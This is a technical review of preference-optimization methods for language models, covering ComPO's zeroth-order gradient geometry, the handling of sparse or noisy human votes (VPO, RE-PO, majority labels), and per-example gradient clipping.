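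The cosine rises gradually around a success rate of 0.2, from 0.00157 at 0.19 to 0.00171 at 0.21. The formula therefore supports a threshold of 0.15 or 0.25 just as well as one of 0.2, and is a better reason for reducing the weight gradually than for using a cut-off. ComPO already reduces the weight gradually, because it multiplies each step by $p$.

Some independent evidence suggests that the estimates are mostly noise. In a vector of length 1 with 131 million random Gaussian entries, the typical entry size is about 0.000087, and 1.18% of entries would exceed ComPO's entry threshold of 0.00022. Chen and colleagues report that this threshold keeps the same percentage of entries. The match is looser at other settings. With a threshold of 0.00018, noise alone would leave 3.9% of entries, and they report 6%. With 0.00025, noise would leave 0.4%, and they report 0.15%.

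The counts are much more stable than the directions. Over eight runs of this test, the standard deviation of each pair's count was between 11 and 28, compared with the 14 to 19 expected from independent draws with a fixed success rate. Chen and colleagues (2025) partly attributed the method's robustness to this stability. But a stable count only means that $p$ is well estimated. Two runs with fresh perturbations still move the model in nearly unrelated directions, whose expected cosine is the square of the figures above, less than 0.00001.

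### The unfavourable answers add noise

A favourable answer is more informative than an unfavourable one when $p$ is low. At $p = 0.15$, a favourable answer places the perturbation within a wedge 54 degrees wide, centred on the ideal direction. An unfavourable answer places it somewhere in the other 306 degrees, where many perturbations still point roughly the right way. The two groups contribute equally in total, but there are 5.7 times as many unfavourable answers, so each favourable answer contributes 5.7 times as much on average. ComPO nevertheless gives every answer a weight of either +1 or -1.

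Subtracting the mean answer corrects this imbalance. The estimator becomes

$$\hat g \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^m (y_i - \bar y)\,z_i, \qquad \bar y = 1 - 2p.$$

The weights are now $-2(1-p)$ for favourable answers and $2p$ for unfavourable ones, or −1.7 and 0.3 at $p = 0.15$. Their ratio matches the ratio of the average contributions exactly, which makes these the best possible weights that depend only on the answer. The useful part of the sum stays the same on average, because the perturbations themselves average to zero. The length of the random part shrinks from $\sqrt m$ to $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\sqrt m$, so the cosine improves by a factor of

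$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The factor is 1.4 at $p = 0.15$, 1.25 at $p = 0.2$ and 1.04 at $p = 0.37$. Because the cosine grows with $\sqrt m$, an improvement by a factor of 1.4 is about the same gain as doubling the number of perturbations.

In the earlier example with unbalanced draws, the update made the preferred response less likely. The seven answers sum to 5, so their mean is 5/7. Subtracting this mean from each answer changes the signed sum from (0.6, 4.0) to (−0.69, 2.29), and the update then points along (0.29, −0.96). This makes the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, without additional oracle judgements.

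Discarding the unfavourable answers would also help at low success rates. Using only the favourable ones multiplies the cosine by $1/(2\sqrt p)$, which is 1.29 at $p = 0.15$ and exceeds 1 whenever fewer than a quarter of the perturbations succeed. Below that threshold, giving the unfavourable answers equal weight, as ComPO does, lowers the cosine. Mean subtraction is better than both equal weighting and discarding at every success rate.

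These corrections would allow a lower skip threshold. With the mean subtracted, a pair at $p = 0.15$ gets a cosine of 0.0018, which is higher than ComPO's present estimate gets for a pair that just passes at 0.2. A threshold of about 0.13 would then guarantee the same cosine as 0.2 does now. Subtracting the mean adds little overhead, because ComPO already keeps a running sum of the signed perturbations and would need only one more, of the unsigned ones.

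Even this may be more work than the output layer requires. ComPO leaves all other layers unchanged, so the model's internal vectors for a given response stay fixed during the perturbations. The exact gradient for each token is then the vector $h$ multiplied by the difference between the observed token and the predicted probabilities, as in the one-token example. One forward pass over each response provides both, without backpropagation through the rest of the model. Summing over tokens gives $g_+$ and $g_-$, which determine the ideal direction exactly, with a cosine of 1. Neither ComPO paper compares the method with this calculation. This is a significant gap, because the comparison would separate the value of the direction $v$ from any effect of the noise around it.

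### What a low success rate does to the update

A cosine of 0.0013 sounds useless, but in so many dimensions it is far from negligible. The component of a purely random unit vector along $g_+$ is typically $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.000087. The update's expected component along $g_+$ is its cosine with $v$ times $\sin(\pi p)$, since $v$ itself lies at an angle to $g_+$. Dividing the expected component by the typical random one gives

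$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sin^2(\pi p)\,\sqrt m.$$

With 1,600 perturbations, this ratio is 6.6 at $p = 0.15$ and 11 at $p = 0.2$, so a sufficiently small step would almost certainly make the preferred response more likely and, by symmetry, the dispreferred one less likely. Even at $p = 0.08$, the ratio is 2 and the chance is about 98%.

Zeroing the small entries weakens this protection considerably. If the useful signal in each entry is well below the noise, keeping the largest 1.18% of entries leaves about 31% of the vector's length and reduces the ratio by the same factor. The ratio falls to 2.0 at $p = 0.15$ and to 3.4 at $p = 0.2$. The signal is probably this weak in Mistral-7B, since it would stand out only if about a thousand entries or fewer carried most of the gradient, and a single token has 4,096 weights. With zeroing, a threshold between 0.1 and 0.2 looks more sensible than it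 did before, because the sign of the effect starts to become doubtful in that range.

The expected benefit also falls steeply. For a given gradient length, it is proportional to the step length times $\sin^2(\pi p)$, and the step length is proportional to $p$. The eighth pair would thus gain about a tenth as much as the fifth from one update, while its random movement would be about 40% as long. The best argument for skipping such a pair seems to be that the update would probably still help it a little, but very little relative to how much the random movement changes the model's behaviour on other prompts.

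### The counts contradict the theorem's assumption

If a single smooth objective matched the oracle, as ComPO's convergence theorem assumes, every pair would have a success rate near one half. The 2026 proof allows at most 5% of the answers to have the wrong sign, so the expected count of favourable answers would be between 720 and 880 out of 1,600. The highest of the ten averages that Chen and colleagues report is 591. The difference is too large to be sampling error, since the standard deviation of a single count is about 20.

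One might reply that the model could be near a minimum of the hidden objective, where most perturbations make things worse and the proof's sign lemma doesn't apply. But no objective can match the oracle in any case, smooth or otherwise. Consider three versions of a model, A, B and C, whose log-likelihoods differ slightly:

| Version | Preferred response, relative to A | Dispreferred response, relative to A |
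|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| C | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Moving from A to C raises both likelihoods, and moving back lowers both. The oracle returns +1 each time, so neither version's objective value can be lower than the other's, and the two must be equal. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so A and B must also have equal values. But moving from A to B raises the preferred response's likelihood and lowers the other's, which earns the favourable answer and requires a lower value at B. Such versions exist whenever the two likelihoods can move independently, as they can for any pair whose gradients don't lie on one line.

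The underlying reason is that the oracle accepts only changes that improve two goals at once. A single number can't represent this, because in many pairs of models, each model is better on a different goal. The theorem is valid, but its central assumption fails for essentially every real preference pair. ComPO's steps can still help, because the average update points along $v$ whether or not a hidden objective exists.

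The pattern of errors also differs from the one in either proof. In 2025 Chen and colleagues assumed that signs flip at random, which would turn favourable answers into unfavourable ones as often as the reverse and leave the success rate at one half. ComPO's errors, measured against $v$, all go in one direction. Every favourable answer is correct, because the whole wedge lies on the same side as $v$. The errors are all perturbations that would have moved the model towards $v$ but failed one of the oracle's two conditions. They make up $\tfrac12 - p$ of all answers, or 35% at $p = 0.15$.

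One-sided errors reduce the cosine less than the same number of random flips. At $p = 0.15$, random flips would multiply the cosine by 0.30 instead of 0.45, because they would affect well-aligned perturbations as often as poorly aligned ones. In ComPO, the wrongly rejected perturbations lie toward the edges of the half-plane around $v$, where they matter less, but they are still far more common than the 2026 proof allows.

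A success rate of 0.2 is the point at which 70% of answers are correct, the same percentage that the 2025 sign lemma guarantees. The match may be a coincidence, and Chen and colleagues don't draw this connection. They say they chose the skip threshold by looking at the distribution of counts and cutting off its lower tail.

### Where the geometry may fail

The angle formula assumes that each perturbation is small enough for the likelihoods to change in proportion to it, but large enough for the computer to register the change. The second assumption is more worrying. For Mistral-7B, the stated radius of 0.0005 spread over 131 million parameters changes a typical weight by about 4 × 10⁻⁸. A log-likelihood typically changes by 4 × 10⁻⁸ times the length of its gradient. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers between 32 and 64 are about 4 × 10⁻⁶ apart, so a log-likelihood of that magnitude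 would register the typical change only if its gradient were longer than about 90. Longer responses usually have log-likelihoods of larger magnitude, where the spacing is wider.

Rounding lowers the success rate, because the oracle treats a tie as unfavourable. Weights stored in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, would lose most of the perturbation, because neighbouring numbers near 0.01 are 6 × 10⁻⁵ apart in that format, more than a thousand times the typical perturbation. The released files of ComparisonPO's *Qwen3-4B-OnlineComPO*, a model trained with a later version of the method, contain both 32-bit and bfloat16 numbers. This is only weak evidence about the precision used in the ten-pair experiment, which had different settings. But some low counts may reflect rounding rather than similar gradients. Computing the exact output-layer gradients for the same ten pairs and comparing their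 angles with the counts would show whether they do.

Curvature probably matters little at the perturbation radius but much more for the update. The length of ComPO's step is $p$ times a chosen scale, so with a scale of 1, a pair at $p = 0.25$ gets a step of length 0.25 before zeroing and about 0.08 after it. Even the shorter length is more than 150 times the radius at which the oracle tested the perturbations, and over that distance the likelihoods may not change as their gradients would predict. With the other layers fixed, the log-likelihood of a response is a concave function of the output-layer weights (it curves downwards in every direction), so the random part of a large step tends to lower both responses' likelihoods.

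The likelihood measurements fit this account but don't prove it. In three trials on the Llama pair discussed earlier, with the larger of two step sizes, Chen and colleagues found that the dispreferred response's log-likelihood fell by 0.107 to 0.115, while the preferred response's rose by only 0.008 to 0.033. A difference in the lengths of the two gradients could produce the same asymmetry. Chen and colleagues also reported mixed results for Mistral-7B in 2025 and suggested limited model capacity as a possible cause. Noise in a step this large could also explain them.

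### What happens with more perturbations

Chen and colleagues in effect tested a prediction of the cosine formula by varying the number of perturbations on Mistral-7B-Instruct. ComPO rescales its estimate to length 1, so using more perturbations doesn't make the step longer on average and only increases its useful part, in proportion to $\sqrt m$. If the steps are small enough for benchmark scores to respond proportionally, the gain over the starting model should also grow with $\sqrt m$.

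The benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's responses against baseline responses that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote. Before ComPO, the model trained by DPO on the larger-margin pairs had a length-controlled win rate of 23.89% and a raw win rate of 16.15%. The table shows the average percentage-point gains over these scores across five runs, next to the values of the best-fitting curve of the form constant × $\sqrt m$.

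| Perturbations per pair | Length-controlled gain | √m curve | Raw gain | √m curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.17 | 1.33 |
| 1,600 | 1.13 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.88 |
| 3,300 | 2.02 | 1.94 | 3.06 | 2.71 |
| 5,400 | 2.60 | 2.49 | 3.54 | 3.46 |

The agreement is good for the length-controlled rate, where every difference is smaller than the standard error of about 0.4 points. It is rougher for the raw rate, where the result for 1,600 perturbations falls short by nearly two standard errors. If gains were proportional to $m$, they would be 6.75 times as large at 5,400 perturbations as at 800, which the data clearly exclude. However, four data points can't distinguish a square root from, say, a logarithm. The starting scores are also reported without a measure of variation, and an error in one would shift every gain in its column.

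The benefit of a step depends on the length of the gradient as well as the cosine. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues perturbed parts of two more layers as well as the output layer, which raised the number of perturbed parameters from 0.13 to 0.25 billion. For the same number of perturbations, the formula predicts a 28% lower cosine. The average length-controlled win rate nevertheless rose from 25.02% to 26.00%, and the raw rate from 17.50% to 18.19%. These differences are about one standard deviation between runs, so they may be partly due to chance. But they are compatible with the geometry, because the additional parameters also lengthen the gradient, and a step at a slightly worse angle to a longer gradient can achieve more.

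Using more perturbations takes more time. On 30 GPUs, 600 perturbations of the output layer took 50 seconds, so a pair needs a little over two minutes with 1,600 perturbations and seven and a half minutes with 5,400. For 100 pairs, that is 3.7 hours against 12.5. The eighth pair would need four times as many perturbations to match the fifth pair's cosine, or about twice as many with the mean subtracted. ComPO uses the same number for every pair and applies the skip threshold only after running them all. The first 200 answers would already be enough to estimate a success rate near 0.2 to within about 0.03, early enough to abandon a hopeless pair or give more perturbations to a promising one.

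## Pairs judged by only a few people or models

Chen and colleagues could query ComPO's oracle 1,600 times about one pair because each query took little computation. A person's vote costs far more, so many preference pairs have only one. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early use of RLHF, researchers usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons, although their labellers agreed with each other only 72% of the time. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that current projects make strikingly different choices, such as how many annotators to use, often without giving reasons.

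### What a handful of votes can establish

Suppose that a share $q$ of all suitable raters would choose response A over response B, and that $n$ of them vote independently. The share of votes for A then has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. If $q$ is above one half and $n$ is odd, the majority picks the wrong response with probability

$$\sum_{k=0}^{(n-1)/2}\binom{n}{k}\,q^k(1-q)^{n-k}.$$

| Votes | Standard error at 70% support | Majority wrong at 55% support | At 70% support | At 90% support |
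|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 45% | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 43% | 22% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 41% | 16% | 1% |
| 11 | 0.14 | 37% | 8% | 0.03% |

At 55% support, even eleven votes often produce the wrong majority, though the mistake matters less because the responses are nearly equal. Adding a second vote to the first does not make the label more accurate. At 70% support, two raters disagree 42% of the time, and if a coin toss settles those ties, the label is wrong 30% of the time, the same as with one vote.

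People also sometimes judge the same pair differently a second time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs.

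If raters share a bias, for instance towards longer answers, their votes aren't independent, and extra votes only make the biased result more certain. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, where a model answers the same question many times and its most common answer becomes the label. The chance that this label differs from the model's most probable answer falls exponentially with the number of answers sampled. If the most probable answer is wrong, sampling more answers therefore makes a wrong label more likely. The same should hold when a single judge model votes repeatedly on a pair.

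### What a wrong vote does to the DPO gradient

In the DPO gradient, the bracket $b$ is the log-likelihood gradient of A minus that of B, and $\rho$ is the margin in favour of A. A vote for A gives the gradient $-\beta\,\sigma(-\rho)\,b$, and a vote for B gives $+\beta\,\sigma(\rho)\,b$. The two gradients are exact opposites when the margin is zero. Once the margin favours A, a mistaken vote for B has a larger weight than a vote for A.

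Averaging over raters gives

$$-\beta\,\big(q-\sigma(\rho)\big)\,b,$$

which is zero when $\sigma(\rho) = q$. Training on very many single votes would therefore settle at the margin that matches the raters' true support, 0.85 for $q = 0.7$. Single votes make the gradient noisy, but they don't bias it. Majority labels are less noisy and do bias it. With eleven votes the majority picks A 92% of the time, so training would settle at a margin of 2.47, as if 92% of raters preferred A.

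Each pair usually has one fixed label, and a large model can fit that label individually instead of averaging it with others. The DPO loss for a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so the loss does not limit how far one judge's mistaken label can push the model.

### Replacing the label with an estimate

Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, proposed vote-based preference optimization (VPO), which replaces the hard label with an estimate of $q$. They start from a symmetric prior distribution, Beta$(c,c)$, and update it with the votes. With $v_A$ votes for A and $v_B$ for B, the mean of the updated distribution is

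$$t = \frac{v_A + c}{v_A + v_B + 2c}.$$

With $c = 1$, every value of $q$ is equally likely before any votes are counted. The estimate is then 0.67 after a vote of one to none, 0.92 after ten to none, and 0.52 after 15 to 14. The ordinary vote share is 1 for both unanimous results, with an estimated standard error of zero, which is overconfident after one vote.

VPO's version of the DPO loss is $-t\log\sigma(\rho) - (1-t)\log\sigma(-\rho)$, and its gradient is $-\beta(t-\sigma(\rho))\,b$. At a margin of zero, the gradient's weight is $0.50\beta$ for a hard label, $0.42\beta$ for ten unanimous votes and $0.17\beta$ for a single vote. The gradient vanishes at a margin of $\log(t/(1-t))$, which is 0.69 for one vote and 2.40 for ten, and above that point it reverses and lowers the margin. VPO therefore gives a sparsely judged pair less weight and limits how far the pair can move the model. The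 limit is loose, since with $\beta = 0.1$ a single vote can still raise the odds of A against B by a factor of 1,024.

If every pair has exactly one vote, VPO gives them all the same target, 0.67. It then becomes conservative DPO (cDPO), which assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong, in this case one third.

The 2024 experiments used two older models, Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B, and a loose notion of votes. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the "votes" are Reddit scores, calculated as upvotes minus downvotes plus one. A score of 15 can come from 14 voters or from several hundred, and one reader can vote for both comments. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's responses with those of the model before preference training, so 50% means no change. These are the win rates on prompts from AlpacaFarm, a separate dataset:

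| Method | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 7B, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.92% | 32.66% | 24.19% |
| cDPO, 30% of labels assumed wrong | 49.61% | 52.12% | 45.21% |
| VPO's version of DPO | 57.05% | 55.42% | 49.63% |

The large gain on LLaMA mostly makes up for damage DPO had done, and cDPO achieved most of that gain without using vote counts. On Pythia, VPO's advantage over DPO is smaller than the reported standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

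Cho, Park and Lee also trained Pythia on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored each response from 1 to 10. They used 2 to the power of the score as the vote count, so a one-point difference gives a target close to 0.67 for all but the lowest scores. The target therefore reflects the strength of one judgement rather than the number of judgements. VPO raised the AlpacaFarm win rate from 53.92% to 56.90% but lowered the length-controlled rate from 58.12% to 56.55%.

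Lowering the prior parameter $c$ from 1 to 0.3 cut Pythia's win rate from 57.05% to 49.12%, although the targets hardly changed (for scores of 14 and 9, the target rose from 0.600 to 0.606). An eight-point drop after such a small change in the targets suggests that results vary a lot between training runs, in which case differences of one or two points mean little. The idea behind VPO seems statistically sound to me, but these experiments are weak evidence for it.

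In later work, Wang and colleagues also scaled updates by vote agreement. Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, reweights the pairs built from each question according to how much the model's sampled answers agree. When the answers disagree, it shifts weight towards pairs that the model already ranks as the label does, which makes the update more conservative. Across six reasoning benchmarks and five models, it matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 settings. This supports VPO only indirectly, because the votes come from the model itself and the method also includes a cache that reduces forgetting.

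### Turning votes into reward differences

A vote share also carries information about how much better one response is. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, use it to estimate a gradient. Like ComPO, their method perturbs the model's parameters, but people then compare new outputs from the two versions. Applied to a language model with $d$ parameters, one iteration works as follows:

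1. Draw a random direction $v$ of length 1 and add $\mu v$ to the parameters, where $\mu$ is small.
2. Generate $N$ pairs of responses, each with one response from the current model and one from the perturbed model.
3. Ask $M$ people to vote on each pair, and let $u$ be the share who prefer the perturbed model's response.
4. Convert each share to a reward difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model this is $\log(u/(1-u))$, the inverse of the sigmoid.
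5. Average the $N$ differences, multiply the average by $(d/\mu)\,v$, and step in that direction.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, seven votes out of ten give an estimated reward difference of $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. Ten out of ten give $\log(1/0)$, which is infinite, and a pair with only one vote always has this problem. Zhang and Ying therefore trim each vote share to lie between $\Delta$ and $1-\Delta$. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and a known maximum $H$, so no true difference can exceed $H$. For the Bradley–Terry model they set $\Delta = \sigma(-H)$, which keeps every estimate between $-H$ and $H$.

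This keeps the estimates finite but doesn't make them accurate. Suppose the true difference is 1 and $H$ is 5. Three voters unanimously choose the better response 39% of the time, and each time the estimate is 5. The average estimate is 2.05, about twice the true difference. With eleven voters, the average is 1.18. If $H$ were 1, three voters would give an average of 0.56, which is too low. More votes per pair reduce this bias, but averaging over more pairs doesn't remove it, because it affects every pair.

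Zhang and Ying's convergence bound has a separate term for voting error, proportional to $d^2\sqrt{\log M}/\sqrt{M}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $M$ is the number of votes per pair. For the 131 million parameters of Mistral-7B's output layer, and ignoring constants, this term stays above 1 until each pair has about $10^{34}$ votes. The bound shows that the method converges, but it isn't useful for choosing $M$ for a language model. Zhang and Ying tested the method in stochastic reinforcement learning environments, where it outperformed DPO.

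Trimming also treats a vote of three to none like one of 300 to none. Using VPO's estimate instead of the trimmed share would give 1.39 for three unanimous votes and 2.40 for ten. In the example with three voters, the average estimate would be 0.63, which is too low but much safer than 2.05 when the estimate multiplies a step. Both approaches rely on the Bradley–Terry formula to convert shares into rewards. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) addresses the case where the right conversion is unknown.

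### Requiring a minimum number of votes

A simpler policy is to exclude pairs with too few votes. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024) describes a model that writes memory aids for difficult English words. Over three months, 45 students used a flashcard app and supplied 2,684 preferences, which came from direct choices between two mnemonics, ratings, and how quickly students learned a word. The researchers excluded pairs with two or fewer labels, and the remaining pairs had 3.57 labels on average.

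They also built a statistical model that combined all three kinds of evidence into one label per pair, and wanted to compare this label with the students' direct choices. The two labels almost always agreed on the filtered pairs, so the researchers added back the pairs with exactly two votes. Disagreement rose to 20%, though some of it probably arose because the researchers also used only a random sample of the statistical model's output, to make the labels more variable.

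The extra disagreement made no visible difference to the trained models. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on combined labels in 19% of comparisons and the model trained on direct choices in 21%, and called the rest ties. But both models had trained on the sparsely judged pairs, so the comparison can't show whether excluding those pairs helps.

In another experiment in the mnemonic study, the researchers added 117 pairs on which the students' direct votes had tied and 12 with no direct votes, using the combined evidence to label them. The resulting model won 28% of comparisons against a model trained on 348 directly labelled pairs and lost 18%, a statistically significant difference. Pairs that direct votes alone could not label were worth keeping once other evidence supplied a label. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* similarly reports that labels given with low confidence improved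 the reward model less than high-confidence ones, but that including them was still better than omitting them.

A minimum vote count is also a crude measure of evidence. With a uniform prior, a 2-0 vote implies an 88% chance that most raters prefer the winner, while a 2-1 vote implies only 69%. A three-vote minimum therefore excludes the pair with stronger evidence and keeps the one with weaker evidence. VPO ranks them correctly, estimating 0.75 for the 2-0 vote and 0.60 for the 2-1 vote.

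### Learning which annotators to trust

A pair with one vote may come from an annotator who has labelled hundreds of others. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use this to estimate each annotator's reliability $\eta$, the probability that a label from that person is correct. If $\rho$ is now the margin in favour of the labelled preference, the probability that the label is correct is

$$w = \frac{\eta\,\sigma(\rho)}{\eta\,\sigma(\rho) + (1-\eta)\,(1-\sigma(\rho))}.$$

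The method, RE-PO, trains the model with $w$ as a soft target, as VPO does with $t$. It then moves its estimate of each annotator's reliability towards the average $w$ of their labels, and repeats. This is an expectation–maximisation algorithm, a standard way to estimate hidden quantities and model parameters together. In the main experiments, the estimate for every annotator started at 0.9, and each batch moved it 10% of the way to the new average.

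Suppose that the model gives the labelled preference a probability of only 10%. A label from an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 then has a 50% chance of being correct, and one from an annotator at 0.6 has a 14% chance. Substituting $w$ into the gradient gives the weight of the update:

| Model's probability for the labelled preference | DPO weight | RE-PO weight, $\eta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.50\beta$ | $0.40\beta$ |
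| 25% | $0.75\beta$ | $0.50\beta$ |
| 10% | $0.90\beta$ | $0.40\beta$ |
| 1% | $0.99\beta$ | $0.07\beta$ |

RE-PO almost ignores the labels that the model finds least plausible, but it doesn't correct them. In the batch algorithm, $w$ is always larger than $\sigma(\rho)$ while $\eta$ is above one half, so the model still moves very slightly towards the suspect label. Cao and colleagues write that a very low $w$ flips the update towards the true preference, but this can't happen while $\eta$ is in that range.

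Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on the MultiPref dataset, which has 227 annotators. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each comparison has four annotations, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from crowdworkers. Most of the estimated reliabilities were close to 1, but some were much lower. On AlpacaEval 2, RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 36.7% with DPO to 41.1%, and Mistral-7B-Instruct's from 28.8% to 31.8%. The gains were similar, 4.1 and 2.7 points, when DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was the judge.

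It is unclear how much of this comes from knowing who the annotators are. UltraFeedback doesn't identify its annotators, so Cao and colleagues treated all its labels as one person's, and still gained 3.3 points over DPO with Llama and 7.0 with Mistral. The weighting may therefore produce most of the gain even with a single shared reliability, and running that version on MultiPref would show whether it does. The Mistral gain also depended heavily on the starting reliability, falling from 7.0 points to about 2.5 when that value was 0.75 or 0.99 instead of 0.9.

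RE-PO's main risk is that it estimates annotators' reliability from the model's own preferences. Cao and colleagues proved that these estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to give too much weight to wrong labels. Annotators with unusual but sincere values could also lose influence.

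### More votes or more pairs

With money for 3,000 votes, a project can label 3,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs three times. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) studied this choice for ordinary classification, using 12 datasets with simulated labelling errors. When unlabelled examples were free, the better choice depended on the quality of the labels and the amount of data. On a mushroom dataset with 100 examples and labels that were right 60% of the time, relabelling old examples worked better than labelling new ones. With 50 examples and labels that were right 80% of the time, labelling new examples worked better.

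Repeated labelling did better when examples were expensive. If an example cost three times as much as a label, and labels were right 60% of the time, buying five labels per example beat buying one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. At that accuracy, keeping the proportions of the votes tended to work better than taking the majority, which supports using soft targets, as VPO does. At 80% accuracy, the choice between proportions and majority made no difference.

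A standard sampling calculation explains much of this. Suppose that the ideal gradients of different pairs have variance $S$, that each vote adds variance $V$, and that preparing a pair costs as much as $a$ votes. For a fixed budget, the average gradient is most precise with

$$n = \sqrt{aV/S}$$

votes per pair, or one vote if the formula gives less. Two responses from a language model usually cost very little compared with a person's time, so $a$ is close to zero and one vote per pair is the best choice. This supports the common practice, as long as training averages over many pairs and uses every vote. The case for repeated votes is stronger when prompts are hard to obtain, when the model trains on the same pairs many times, or when a filter needs to know which individual pairs are reliable.

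Extra votes can be directed to selected examples. Sheng and colleagues found that relabelling the examples with the most evenly split votes worked badly in the long run, because the procedure kept returning to the same few. Their best rule chose examples by combining uncertainty about the true label, given the votes, with uncertainty about the trained model's prediction. At 60% label accuracy, this rule reached an average classification accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when every example received the same number of labels.

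*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) gives another reason not to devote much effort to close pairs. In a simulated lunar landing task, wrong answers on a random 25% of comparisons cut the final score from 262 to 70. When about as many errors fell on near-ties, the score was 258. A version of the method with a critic, a learned estimate of future reward, withstood both kinds of error. These are control tasks, but the DPO gradient suggests a similar pattern, since at a margin of zero the average update is proportional to $q - \tfrac12$, which is small for a near-tie.

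Recent work on preference data mostly asks which comparisons to buy:

- *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats the choice of pairs for DPO as a problem of experimental design, with the aim of getting the best final model from a limited number of labels.
- *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) finds that the best selection method depends on the budget. An adaptive method called Swiss InfoGain did best when annotations were limited, and a ranking method called Borda–Copeland did best when they were almost unlimited.
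- *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends more effort per comparison when human labels are scarce, and more comparisons when a judge model makes labels cheap. The extra effort there means choosing the preferred response from a larger set of candidates, which makes each comparison more informative without adding votes.

At a much larger scale, the reward-model project *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a seed dataset brought almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs improved the reward model steadily. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each, and an automatic process curated tens of millions more. Curation changes which pairs remain as well as how accurate their labels are, so the result doesn't show how much a second or third vote on the same pair would have helped.

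How much another vote helps also depends on who casts it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, recommends choosing the comparison and the annotator together, so that each new vote adds as much information as possible. Reliability estimates like RE-PO's could guide that choice. For instance, a pair with one doubtful vote could be sent to a more reliable annotator before a filter removes it.

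## Capping or shrinking the gradient of each pair

When no one can provide another label for a doubtful pair, the training algorithm can still limit how much that pair changes the model. The simplest way is to cap the norm of the pair's gradient. This stops one pair from outweighing all the others, but it offers little protection against wrong labels. Several recent methods therefore weight each pair according to its DPO margin or the probability of the dispreferred response.

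### One cap per pair or one per batch

Norm clipping can cap each pair's gradient or only the batch average, and only the first changes the relative weights of the pairs.

Suppose a batch has 64 gradients, one per pair. One has length 100, and the other 63 have length 1 and share a direction at right angles to it. The average is (1.56, 0.98), where the first entry comes entirely from the long gradient. Capping the average at length 1 gives (0.85, 0.53), so one pair still has 1.6 times the influence of the other 63 combined. Capping each gradient at length 1 before averaging gives (0.02, 0.98).

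As a side effect, the batch cap also reduced the influence of the 63 ordinary pairs by 46%, because their batch contained the long gradient. Without that gradient, the cap would not have reduced their influence at all.

In ordinary training, backpropagation normally produces only the average gradient, so capping each pair's gradient takes more memory because the algorithm must store them separately. Zeroth-order training avoids this extra memory use by reducing each example to a single number.

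### Clipping in zeroth-order training

In November 2026, Gollapudi and colleagues analyzed the effect of per-example clipping in zeroth-order training. Their algorithm draws a random Gaussian direction $u$ and estimates the slope of each example's loss along $u$ from two nearby points. It clips each slope to between $-c$ and $c$, then moves the model's parameters along $u$, against the average clipped slope.

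For a small perturbation, the slope is $u^\top g$, where $g$ is the example's gradient. Over random directions this number has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\|g\|$. By Stein's identity, a standard result about normal variables, the average contribution of a clipped example is $g$ multiplied by the probability that its slope escapes the cap. That probability is

$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{c}{\|g\|}\right) - 1,$$

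where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With $c = 1$, a gradient of length 1 has weight 0.683 and contributes a vector of length 0.68. A gradient of length 10 has weight 0.080 and contributes 0.80. The second gradient was ten times as long, but its influence is now only 17% larger. Ordinary norm clipping would have left the first gradient alone, whereas here it loses a third of its length, because its slope exceeds 1 in 32% of directions.

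When $c$ is very small, every example contributes about $0.8c$ in the direction of its gradient, so all examples count equally in the update. ComPO's yes-or-no answers are similar in that they carry no information about size.

Gollapudi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million parameters, on four classification tasks, and repeated one of the tasks with OPT, a model with 1.3 billion. Most of the detailed tests used SNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The training set had 1,536 examples, the batch size was 64, and each run lasted 10,000 steps. These are the SNLI test accuracies over five random seeds:

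| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No clipping | 80.9% |
| Cap on each example, $c$ from 5 to 100 | 82.6% to 83.0% |
| Cap on the batch average, best setting | 81.1% |
| Winsorized mean, best setting | 81.1% |

The Winsorized mean replaces the few highest slopes in a batch with the next highest, and the few lowest with the next lowest. Because its bounds depend on the batch, it changes only those few slopes, whereas a tight fixed threshold can cap nearly all of them. At the start of training, fixed thresholds of 5 or less capped 60 to 64 of the 64 slopes.

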